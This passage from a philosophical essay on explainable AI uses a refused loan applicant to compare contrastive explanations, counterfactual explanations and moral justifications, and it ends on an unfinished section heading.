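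Van Fraassen questions the rule that a shadow can't explain the height of whatever casts it. In his story, a guest on a French terrace complains about the long shadow of a tower. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower 175 feet high to mark the years since Marie Antoinette's birth. A maid later tells the guest that the Chevalier chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace every evening, because he had first declared his love there to a woman he later killed. If she is right, the shadow helps to explain the tower's height. Strictly, though, the Chevalier's wish for the shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before he built the tower, so the cause still comes first.

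Van Fraassen judges a relevant answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. His example of the last test is a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admits the two at about the same rate. This happens because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. If Janet applied to history and was rejected, "she applied to history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to her chances.

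### Lipton's difference condition

Van Fraassen leaves the relevance relation open, while Lipton restricts it to causes. Lipton's difference condition, quoted in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton starts with a fire that oxygen and a spark both caused, but that normally only the spark explains. If the question is why the building burned today and not yesterday, the condition correctly rules out oxygen, which was also present yesterday. In a workshop where sparks fly all day and oxygen is kept out, an oxygen leak would explain the fire.

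Absences are harder to handle. Ada didn't win the lottery, inherit money or get a raise, and any of these might have got her the loan. Lavelle and Botterill's *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* slightly amends Lipton's condition to separate the absences that explain from the countless ones that don't. If Ada is compared with an actual approved applicant who hasn't won the lottery either, her not winning it doesn't explain why that applicant got a loan and she didn't.

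Lewis accepts that people ask contrastive questions. He visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been a reason to visit any of the others too. But he denies that explanation needs a special theory of context. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and people can do this well or badly in the same ways as they can describe Melbourne's tram network. The foil only indicates which part of the history the listener wants to hear about.

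He also thinks questions without a foil have answers, and that chance events show why we need both kinds of question. Suppose the lender has money for one more loan and draws lots between two applicants with equal scores. The loser can learn how the draw came about. But nothing explains why she lost rather than won, because everything before the draw would have been the same if she had won.

A defender of contrast can accept most of this. According to Miller, Lipton replies that answering "why P rather than not-P?" would take all the causes of P, so without a more specific foil the explainer has no principled place to stop. Lewis accepts this because he thinks people can have more or less of an explanation and never need the whole. The remaining dispute is mostly about language. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the plain and contrastive readings, properly understood, are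 equivalent. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the view that context settles both what is relevant and what the contrast is. On either view, the part of the history that Ada needs depends on what she is comparing her refusal with, so the clerk should do the same thing.

### How people choose among causes

Tim Miller wrote *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* because he thought computer scientists were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and drew four main conclusions. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, which is called the foil. They select one or two causes from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things in conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the other person already believes.

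Some evidence for the first conclusion comes from Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who asked one group to describe robots and another to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. In studies of context-aware software, which are closer to Ada's case, Lim and Dey found that users often asked "Why not...?"

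The evidence on selection comes largely from studies using stories about bad outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car, and asked them to finish a sentence beginning "if only". People who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who had read that he left work early tended to change the time. When asked to imagine being the teenager's family, people more often changed something the teenager had done.

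In a study by Girotto and colleagues, people read about a man who gets home too late to save his wife, after a stop at a bar and three unavoidable delays. They overwhelmingly wished he had not stopped at the bar, whether or not the stop was unusual for him and wherever it came in the sequence. McCloy and Byrne used a similar story with several voluntary stops, and people were more likely to wish away the ones they thought inappropriate, such as a stop for a burger. So unusualness is only one of several influences on which event people wish had been different, and a person's control over an event can outweigh it.

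Miller's claim about probabilities also applies to Ada. A student who gets 50% in an exam and asks why will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Ada would learn just as little from hearing that the lender refuses most people with scores like hers.

Miller's first conclusion is the most disputed. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, deny that every why-question has an implied foil. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. The experiments also support Miller's advice to designers only indirectly. In most of the selection studies, people judged accidents or other people's behaviour, and almost none involved someone with a stake in an algorithm's output. It is reasonable to expect similar habits there, but the studies don't establish this.

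If these habits carry over, they could mislead Ada. Suppose she moved two years ago. The move was unusual and within her control, so she and the clerk would both tend to blame it. Whether they would be right depends on the comparison.

### Ada against three foils

Because the lender's rule is a weighted sum, the difference between any two scores can be divided exactly among the inputs. Each input's share is the other applicant's value minus Ada's, multiplied by that input's weight. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and five years at one address, for a score of 28.6. Another applicant has the same income and years at one address as Ada but a debt of only 4, and gets a loan with a score of 20.8. Suppose also that the lender approved Ada just before she moved, when she had the same income and debt as now but had lived in her old flat for six years.

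| Ada compared with | Their score | Points from income | Points from debt | Points from years | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 28.6 | 5 | 1.6 | 6 | 12.6 |
| The approved applicant with less debt | 20.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Ada before her move | 24 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Debt is the least important factor when Ada is compared with the average applicant, the only factor when she is compared with the approved applicant, and irrelevant when she is compared with her earlier self. All three explanations are true, and Ada and the formula are the same in each. The foils also differ in kind, since two are other cases and one is Ada at an earlier time. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* makes this point with the question of why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple, which changes the eater but not the fruit.

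Feature attributions often explain how an applicant's score differs from the average, but Ada probably wants to know why she fell below the cutoff. The average applicant is 8.6 points above the cutoff, so Ada could be below average and still be approved. Years accounts for the largest share of the gap between her score and the average, yet if she matched the average on income and debt but not on years, she would score 22.6 and get her loan.

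Each input's share of the difference is also less clear when a model multiplies its inputs. Suppose the score were income × years, so that Ada had 80 points and the average applicant 250. Raising her income from 40 to 50 first adds 20 points, and then raising her years from two to five adds 150. In the opposite order, years add 120 and income adds 50. Methods that use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average over the possible orders, which here gives income 35 points and years 135. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the model's behaviour.

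Comparing applicants also takes the rule itself for granted. In Kasirzadeh's (2019) *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, the rejected job applicant Nora learns that the company hired a man called Aron, who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his jobs. This explains why the algorithm preferred him, but it leaves out that the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, because replacing people is expensive. If Nora's foil is a company that defines a good employee differently, comparing her with Aron doesn't help.

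### Searching for the nearest change

For an opaque model, nobody can read the differences off a formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose searching for counterfactual explanations instead. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls these contrastive in Miller's sense, because they point to changes that would have led to another outcome.

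Training a model usually means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the errors are small. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data. They look for the altered person x′ who makes the following quantity as small as possible, while they increase λ:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. For Ada, x is (40, 10, 2) and y′ is 20. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, d, penalises changing her data too much. With a small λ, the search could leave her data almost unchanged and miss the target, so the researchers raise λ until the output is close enough.

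They suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes after dividing each one by how much that input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs of |change in the input| ÷ MAD of the input

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose it is 10 for income, 5 for debt and 2 for years. The search then raises Ada's income and changes nothing else. With λ at 1, it stops at an income of 47.8 and a score of 19.9, which is still a refusal. With λ at 10, it reaches 47.98 and 19.99, and larger values of λ bring it arbitrarily close to 48 and 20.

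Ada could close her gap of 4 points exactly by earning 8,000 euros more, owing 5,000 euros less or staying 2 more years at her address. She could also combine these changes in infinitely many ways. Any combination works if 0.5a + 0.8b + 2c = 4, where a is the extra income and b the reduction in debt, both in thousands of euros, and c is the number of extra years. For example, she could earn 2,000 euros more, owe 1,250 euros less and stay one more year. All of these statements are true of the formula, so choosing which to tell her requires a criterion other than truth.

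### Why nearness is contestable

Choosing the nearest change requires a measure of distance, and the result depends on the measure. If we compare the numbers 8, 5 and 2, the two extra years are the smallest change. If we count in months, they become 24 and the debt is the smallest. Dividing each change by its MAD removes this dependence on units but makes the result depend on the lender's other customers. With the figures above, the distances are 0.8 for income, 1 for debt and 1 for years, so income is nearest. If the other customers varied more in how long they had lived in one place, and the MAD for years were 4, the distance for years would fall to 0.5 and Ada would get different advice.

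The result also depends on how the changes are added up. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to alter few inputs, which makes the result easy to state, while minimizing the sum of squared changes spreads the change over all of them. Using squares, with income and debt in thousands of euros and time in years, the nearest point for Ada would be about 409 euros more income, 654 euros less debt and twenty more months at her address.

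Wachter and colleagues show the same effect in a small neural network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They ask what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, squaring the raw changes gave a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Adjusting for how much each input varies gave 2.9 and 34.1. Their preferred measure gave an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

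For the two Black students in the examples, the preferred measure gave counterfactuals that changed their exam scores and also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible situations. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and taking account of what a person can actually change. That is sensible, but it replaces one contestable choice with several. Two more years at an address may be close on some scale, yet Ada can do nothing to speed them up, and whether 8,000 euros more income is harder to get than 5,000 euros less debt depends on her job and her savings. (Who makes this choice matters too, since a lender could pick the counterfactual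 least likely to cause it trouble.)

A slightly altered case can also describe a person who could not exist. In image recognition, the same kind of search finds adversarial examples, which are pictures with barely visible changes that make the model assign a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

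### Changing an input and changing a life

"If your income had been 48, you would have got the loan" is true of the formula but may not be true of Ada's life. Suppose she could earn 48,000 euros only by taking a job in another city. She would then have no years at her new address, and her score would be 24 − 8 + 0 = 16, the same as it is now.

Woodward's account of causation, which Buijsman sets out, is roughly that income is a cause of the score if the score changes when someone intervenes on income without affecting the score by any other route. Typing 48 into the income field meets this condition, but taking the job in another city doesn't, because it also affects the score through her address.

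Wachter and colleagues treat the inputs as independent and use no causal model of people's lives. They defend this on the grounds that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data, and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build or to explain to a layperson. This defence works well for errors. If the lender has recorded Ada's income wrongly, correcting the record won't change where she lives. The defence works less well when she wants to plan, because she needs to know what else would change.

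An article in Stuff makes a stronger criticism. In its example, a bank feeds altered details about an applicant called Sara into its system and finds that a higher income would have got her a loan. The article argues that the bank has discovered only that income and score are correlated, so it may be wrong to tell Sara that it refused her because her income was too low. This criticism goes too far if the bank runs its actual system and alters only the income, because that experiment shows that the output depends on income. But the criticism is correct if the bank also concludes that a raise would get Sara a loan, or that her income makes her likely to default, because the experiment doesn't test either claim.

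Buijsman has a different reservation, which is that a typical counterfactual explanation covers only one case. On Woodward's account, an explanation includes a generalisation that links changes in the input to changes in the output, and a good one covers a wide range of cases. If the lender tells Ada that a debt of 5 would have been enough, she can't work out what the decision would be with a debt of 7, or how much more she would have to earn to make up for it.

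### Pleasing the listener

If a good explanation is one that suits the person who asked, an explainer might satisfy people without informing them. Miller comes close to recommending this. He writes that when the goal is trust, persuading someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause, and a less likely explanation might be better if it is more convincing. The psychology he reviews gives reason to worry about this, because it shows that an explanation can become more convincing as it becomes less likely to be true. Leddo and colleagues found that people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a likelier explanation of his going to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

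Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the related objection that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict what counts as relevant. He allows that a questioner's relevance relation might let in even witches' spells. If Ada believed in astrology and was born in January, "because you were born in January" could be both a relevant answer and a true one.

Van Fraassen can reply that relevance only makes an answer eligible for evaluation. Her birthday would fail that evaluation because the formula ignores it, so it doesn't favour refusal over approval. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, he adds that people don't count something as an explanation unless they have an acceptable theory behind it. The guest's interests on the terrace determine whether he wants to hear about optics or the Chevalier's motives, but not whether the Chevalier killed anyone. Lewis rejects van Fraassen's theory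 of context but agrees on this point. He says that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit at all, whereas "addressing the right question" does.

*Explanatory pragmatism*, which applies this approach to medical AI, defines explainability relative to a context, an audience and a purpose. It claims that this definition has the advantage, among others, of making disagreements about the purpose visible. This is useful in Ada's case, because the lender may want fewer complaints while Ada wants a loan, and an explanation that serves one purpose may not serve the other.

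The pragmatist reply deals well with false and irrelevant answers, but it gives less protection against a true answer to a question the listener didn't ask. If Ada wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her, and the clerk compares her with the average applicant, every figure will be correct, but she will think she was 12.6 points short when she was 4 points short.

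## The case for giving justifications instead of explanations

If the clerk picks the right comparison, Ada will learn that she fell four points short of the cutoff. She will still have no reason to think that a lender should refuse people who score 16. By the early 1980s, computer scientists had encountered the same problem with programs whose code they could read in full.

### What a trace leaves out

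When Swartout wrote *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, researchers were building expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. They explained a program's advice by translating its code, or a record of the steps it had just run, into English. Swartout pointed out that such a translation describes what the program did but can't show why those steps were reasonable. Justifying them takes knowledge that the programmer needs only while writing the program and that doesn't appear in the finished code.

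Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. Suppose it recommends a smaller dose for a patient with a lot of calcium in their blood. A trace would show that the program found a high calcium level and therefore reduced the dose, but it wouldn't show a doctor why calcium matters. The reason is that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to produce beats of its own, so the two together can set off a fatal rhythm.

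A programmer could type that reason, but it would become wrong if someone later changed the rule without updating the text. The XPLAIN system (Swartout, 1983) instead generated the advisory program from general goals, facts about the heart and principles of treatment, and recorded how each piece of code followed from them. A doctor who asked about calcium could then see the facts and principles behind that step.

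XPLAIN's justifications therefore also described where the code came from. Ada's lender can't offer this if a statistical procedure chose the weight of 2 for years at an address because it fitted old loans. Nobody had a reason for that weight that a system could have recorded, so anyone who wants to defend it has to find a reason afterwards. (Whether such a reason can justify a decision that it didn't produce is a separate dispute.)

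### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an algorithm should get moral reasons for its decisions instead of an account of its workings. They claim that understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A patient who reads their organ-allocation rule and finds that it penalizes red sports cars will trust it less. People trust paracetamol although researchers still don't fully know how it works, and the same was once true of aspirin. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust such drugs mainly because they trust the institutions that test and approve them. If the public came to believe that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would stop reassuring anyone. They accept that institutions can abuse this kind of trust.

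The comparison with drugs is less favourable to lenders than it looks. A drug trial measures the outcome patients care about, and compares people who took the drug with people who didn't. A lender usually never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could run something like a trial by lending to a random sample of applicants below the cutoff, but it would have to accept some losses.

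Babic and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an imagined patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A feature attribution would show him which inputs lowered his place. A justification would cover how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he could expect to live afterwards compared with other patients, and whether his race or religion played any part. In an extreme version of the case, 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, fill the first 50 places, and 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom in 57th place, fill the rest. It is hard to see what could justify this, though Babic and colleagues allow that someone might defend it if a lottery had produced the order. Whether there was a lottery is a fact about how the queue was produced, so some justifications need an explanation as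 a premise.

### Understanding why a decision is right

Other philosophers who favour justification ask for more than acceptable reasons. They hold that a person understands why a decision is correct to the extent that she believes it is correct because she grasps the features that make it so. For a medical treatment, these features might be that it serves the patient's interests, it fits what the patient cares about, and the evidence supports the forecast of its effects.

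Different people need to grasp different things about the same decision. A patient mainly needs to see how a treatment fits her priorities, and can take the doctor's word for its likely effects. The doctor needs to see why the evidence makes those effects probable. The patient may have as good a reason as the doctor to believe the forecast without understanding why it is probable, like a child who learns from the fire chief that faulty wiring burned down his house but doesn't understand how it could have.

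Justification, in this sense, is a kind of understanding. Its advocates disagree with Kasirzadeh or Páez about what an affected person should understand, but Hills's account of understanding applies to both answers. Her example about eating meat was already a moral one. With the formula, Ada can work out that the lender would refuse her brother too. If she understood why refusing her was right, she could also work out whether it would be right to refuse him, which the formula doesn't help her do.

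A parole hearing illustrates why these philosophers think that a good track record isn't enough. Suppose a psychiatrist whose predictions of reoffending are extremely reliable says that a prisoner is still dangerous. The prisoner and her family will want to know what makes her dangerous. If the board releases her instead, the public will want to know what has changed. They may ask partly because they doubt the psychiatrist's record, so the example doesn't prove that they would still ask if they fully trusted it. But the prisoner also needs to know the psychiatrist's reasons because she can correct a mistake, such as being blamed for a threat that someone else made, only if she hears about it.

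### Three meanings of "justification"

Writers in this debate use the word for three things that a lender could supply separately:

- Evidence that the system is reliable. The philosopher Juan Durán holds that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable enough. Ada's lender would show her how often people with scores like hers default.
- Reasons, addressed to the person, why this decision is right. The lender would have to argue, for example, that Ada would probably struggle to repay and would end up worse off than without the loan.
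- A public defence of the system's design. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose this, and address it to society as a whole. The lender would publish what its rule is for and how well it works, so that anyone could criticise it.

Loi and colleagues think the public needs to know the system's goal, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, how well the system does by that measure, and whether its owner applies the same rule to everyone. Their example is a stadium that scans faces at the entrance to keep out terrorists. The designers might decide that admitting a terrorist is as bad as turning away an innocent fan, and so aim for the highest share of correct decisions. Once they publish this choice, critics can object that with 50,000 spectators and one terrorist, a system that let everyone in would be right 99.998% of the time.

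Counterfactual explanations leave this information out because, like comparisons between applicants, they take the rule for granted. A counterfactual about one applicant also can't show patterns across many decisions, such as whether wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group. It may even suggest unfairness where there is none. Loi and colleagues note that designers sometimes include race in a model to make its errors more equal between groups, but a counterfactual would show only that a different race would have changed the decision.

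Every lender refuses some people who would have repaid, and lenders would find it hard to tell such a person truthfully why the refusal was right in their case. Loi and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that if institutions are just and officials apply their rules impartially, the resulting shares are just too, whatever they turn out to be. They argue similarly that if a lending rule has acceptable goals, achieves them well enough and applies to everyone, even its mistaken refusals are justified. If the lender made an exception for everybody who asked, the rule would no longer achieve its goals, and if it made one only for a favoured few, it would treat the rest with less respect. Loi and colleagues compare the second kind of exception to a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son.

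This argument works well for errors that nobody could have avoided at a reasonable cost. It works less well if the lender could have avoided many of the errors by asking applicants one more question, such as why they moved. In that case a better rule was available, and the lender can't justify the worse one by applying it consistently.

### A visible proxy and an open question

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that helped allocate extra resources among patients in a health-care system. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used this as a proxy for medical need. The researchers could see the proxy, and the algorithm's cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But at any given predicted cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients.

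For example, suppose two patients will each cost 5,000 dollars next year. One has two chronic illnesses and sees a doctor about every symptom. The other has four and rarely sees a doctor. The algorithm gives them the same priority, and a complete explanation of its output for either patient would be correct.

Whether the allocation is right depends on what it should achieve. If extra care should go to the sickest, the algorithm gives the second patient too little. If it should go to those who will benefit most, cost might be a fair proxy for benefit, provided that people who use little care now would also make little use of extra care. This defence seems weak to the extent that people use little care because of obstacles that extra help could remove, such as distance or inflexible jobs. But someone has to argue the point, because the calculation of predicted cost doesn't settle it.

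Philosophers who prefer justification cite this case because it separates a visible proxy from the question of what is right. It also shows that an explanation can lead people to question whether a system is justified. The researchers thought to compare costs with illness because they knew that the algorithm predicted costs. Someone given only a persuasive statement that the system directed help to patients in need might never have made the comparison.

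A difference between groups isn't enough to determine whether a decision rule is defensible. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and is four times as likely to refuse a Black patient as a white one. The rule may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital more often fails to recognise illness in Black patients.

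### Is reliability enough?

Someone who agrees with Durán can object that reasons add nothing to a good record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. Both predict whether each of 1,000 applicants will default, and their errors are independent. On average, only A will be right for 198 applicants (0.99 × 0.2 × 1,000), and only B will be right for 8 (0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000). A is therefore right in about 96% of the 206 cases where they disagree, so anyone who knows only that the two disagree should side with A.

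But a reader of B's argument has more to go on than A's record. Suppose A predicts that Ada will default, and B's argument against this is that her file has the wrong date for her move. Ada can show the correct date with her lease. A's record comes from files that were mostly accurate, so it is poor evidence about a case in which the file is wrong. An argument should change a reader's mind when it points to a fact that the reader can check and that undermines A's answer in this case.

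Most arguments are less decisive, and their value depends on who reads them. Suppose a reader finds B's argument convincing in 90% of the disagreements in which B is right, and that she sides with B whenever she is convinced. The results depend on how often B's bad arguments convince her too:

| Bad arguments that convince her | Chance that B is right when she is convinced | Her overall accuracy |
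|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 7% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 4% | 81.9% |

If she ignored B, she would be right 99% of the time. She does better than that only if fewer than about 4% of the bad arguments convince her. That is a very high standard, but it falls quickly if A is less accurate. If A were right 90% of the time, B's arguments would improve her accuracy as long as fewer than 40% of the bad ones convinced her.

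Defenders of justification reply that a sound argument supports its conclusion whether or not people can recognise that it is sound. This is true, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to rely on such arguments. Their better reply is that people find mistakes in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, and that journals use peer review for this reason. They also point out that nobody has to choose between reliability and reasons, because a system as accurate as A could give arguments too. Readers who can't tell good arguments from bad would still do better to ignore the arguments.

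They also argue that a system's good record can fail to settle what an expert should do when she disagrees with it. In their example, a very reliable system recommends palliative care for Dave, who has late-stage cancer, while his doctor, Susan, favours chemotherapy. She rechecks her reasoning and finds no mistake. If there is none, the system is probably wrong, so knowing that it is usually right doesn't tell her what to do. She has overlooked how much Dave values the food he shares with his community, which the side effects of chemotherapy would stop him enjoying. An argument that mentioned this would show her the mistake.

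Evidence of reliability can help Susan more than this suggests. Auditors could measure how often the system is right when doctors disagree with it, as with the 96% figure above, and a high rate would give her a good reason to defer. But neither she nor Dave would learn from it why palliative care suits him, so if his priorities changed, they wouldn't know that the recommendation should change too.

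### What a justification should contain

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies the case for justification to credit scoring. It borrows a distinction between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons they give for it). We don't expect a judge to describe their neurons firing, but we also don't accept a judgment that merely reports that an expert witness has decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that buys its scores from an agency should meet the same standard, by giving the applicant the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them.

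Górski also holds that formulas and weights are useless to consumers, which is too sweeping. Ada can use her formula to find out which changes would have got her the loan. One of Górski's main reasons for preferring justifications is that they give people knowledge they can act on, but a counterfactual often does this better.

Tajouri and colleagues wrote a sample justification for a refused loan, in which the lender says that its policy protects applicants from financial risks they can't bear. The lender adds that statistical models and regulatory guidelines determine the income threshold, and that applicants near the threshold can get other products or a new assessment. This is more informative than "your income was too low", but it contains no figures, and the lender could send the same text to everyone it refuses.

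Tajouri and colleagues' study of French university admissions illustrates the trouble with standard replies. Officials defend the national platform, Parcoursup, by saying it complies with the law. Many rejected students believe good marks should earn them a place on the course of their choice, so being told the process was legal doesn't address their complaint. They want someone to discuss their case, but a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period. The researchers favour a real exchange of arguments but admit that French universities are short of the staff and money for it.

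Kolarova and Schmude want justifications to state the values behind a system, include more than one point of view, be open to challenge and suit their recipients. They wrote two examples for a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people. The other lists the agency's own ethical principles, and Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system follows those principles in practice. The sheet is important because, as they acknowledge, an institution can tailor a justification to satisfy its readers while the system discriminates. For the same reason, they want people to get an explanation as well.

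### A letter to Ada

With invented figures, a justification from Ada's lender might read:

> We refused your application for 10,000 euros because we think the risk that you could not repay is too high. Defaulting would leave you in debt and make it harder for you to borrow or rent. To test our rule, we lent to a random sample of people who scored below 20. Among those who scored between 15 and 17, 14% defaulted, compared with 9% of people who scored between 20 and 22. We earn about 600 euros on a loan like this if the borrower repays and lose about 5,400 if they default, so we lose money on any group in which more than 10% default. We count years at an address because, among people with similar incomes and debts, those who had moved recently defaulted more often. We suspect that many of them had also just changed jobs, but we have not confirmed this. We know that the rule counts against people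 who moved for good reasons. Most people with your score would have repaid, and you may be one of them. If you moved for a permanent job, or if our records are wrong, you can send us evidence and a member of staff will reconsider your application.

The letter covers all three meanings of "justification", though not equally well. The default rates, which come from a trial that most lenders haven't run, are evidence of reliability. The sums explain the cutoff by showing that at a default rate of 14%, the lender loses an average of 240 euros per loan. The reasons addressed to Ada are weaker, because the lender doesn't know what a recent move is a proxy for and so can't say whether the feature that makes people default is present in her case. The philosophers who want her to grasp what makes the decision right would consider this a serious omission.

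Ada could also accept every figure and still ask why the lender doesn't offer her a more expensive loan. If it charged enough to earn 900 euros from each borrower who repaid, it would break even at a default rate of about 14.3%. It could then lend to people with her score without losing money, provided the higher price didn't cause more of them to default. The lender may have a good answer, such as a policy against selling expensive credit to people who are already at risk. But until it gives one, it has justified only its refusal to lend to her at the current price.

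## Must a justification state the reasons that produced the decision?

Suppose the lender adopted its formula because it fitted old loans, and calculated the default rates in its letter to Ada only after customers complained. Those rates would have played no part in her refusal. Babic and colleagues hold that the rates could still justify the refusal, because a justification needs only normative reasons, whether or not anyone acted on them. The opposing view is that the rates would justify only a decision the lender could have based on them, not its actual decision.

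### Reasons found afterwards

Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and logic, not on who thought of it or when. If 14% of borrowers like Ada default, and the lender loses money when more than 10% do, the lender has a reason not to lend to her at the current price, even if an outside auditor was the first to notice.

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people find a result from how they defend it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by a fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Chemists accept the ring because it explains, among other things, why replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms gives the same compound.

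The separation is harder to maintain when the evidence is statistical. Suppose the lender tests 20 worthless proxies, and each has a 5% chance of looking predictive by accident. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the lender then cites that proxy's test result as justification without mentioning the other 19, the result will look like much better evidence than it is. So the way the lender found the proxy affects how well the result justifies using it. A fresh trial of that one proxy would solve the problem.

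Babic and colleagues rely more on a comparison with courts. An American appeal judge asks whether a trial judge's stated grounds are sound. She doesn't investigate what actually led the trial judge to the decision, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands, it is relevant whether wetlands connect to rivers, but not whether the judge would like to protect them.

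They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter, but treat this as an extreme exception. This concedes more than they suggest, because a bribed judge can write exactly the same opinion as an honest one. If the bribe matters, then something besides the quality of the stated grounds counts. The comparison also fits Ada's case imperfectly, because the trial judge wrote those grounds as part of making the decision, while nobody at the lender had written any grounds when its formula produced Ada's refusal.

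### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a manager who needs to cut costs may still fire someone purely out of dislike. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action.

Davidson's point that a good reason may fail to explain a decision doesn't refute Babic and colleagues, who accept a causal account of motivating reasons and already agree with it. An opponent needs the further premise that a justification should defend what the decision-maker did, including the grounds on which they did it. Epistemologists have a similar idea, the basing relation, which connects a belief to the evidence on which a person holds it. If a juror hears conclusive evidence but votes to convict out of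 prejudice, the evidence supports the verdict, but the juror isn't justified in believing it.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a decision was right with whether the decision-maker had good grounds for it. The default rates could show that refusing Ada was right, but not that the lender had good grounds when it refused her.

In American law, a court must judge a government agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a holding company had bought its shares during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission penalized them for it. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the order. The Commission might have found that the order was needed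 to protect investors, but it hadn't made any such finding, so the Court wouldn't uphold the order on that basis.

*Chenery* supports the "yes" side less than it first appears to. It concerns the grounds in an agency's official record, not what the agency's members privately wanted. It also lets the agency try again. When the case returned, the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as Justice Murphy wrote in 1947. This time the Supreme Court upheld the order against the managers, on grounds that the Commission had adopted as its own.

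The 1943 opinion also explains why appeal courts treat agencies differently from trial courts. An appeal court may uphold a correct judgment that was reached for the wrong reason, because it can settle the legal question itself, but it can't make a policy choice that the law leaves to an agency. The same distinction is useful in Ada's case. If she doubts that her score is 16, anyone can redo the sum. But it is up to the lender to decide how much risk to accept and whether to count years at an address. An outsider who thinks of a good reason for one of these choices hasn't shown that the lender considered it.

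A stated reason can also conceal a forbidden one. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper company had dismissed a 62-year-old employee, ostensibly to cut costs, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, the company learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have fired her for that alone. The Supreme Court held that the copying couldn't excuse discrimination, since the company hadn't known about it when it dismissed her. But the copying could limit what she received, for example by preventing her from getting her job back.

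Pretexts also lead people to work on the wrong problem. If a lender refuses Ada because of her religion but tells her she owes too much, she may spend a year paying off debt when she should have complained.

Babic and colleagues can condemn this too, because one of their standards for allocating kidneys is that a patient's race or religion should never enter into the decision. But that standard applies to what produces a decision, so nobody can tell whether a hospital has met it without finding out what produced the hospital's decisions.

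### Real reasons that a person can check

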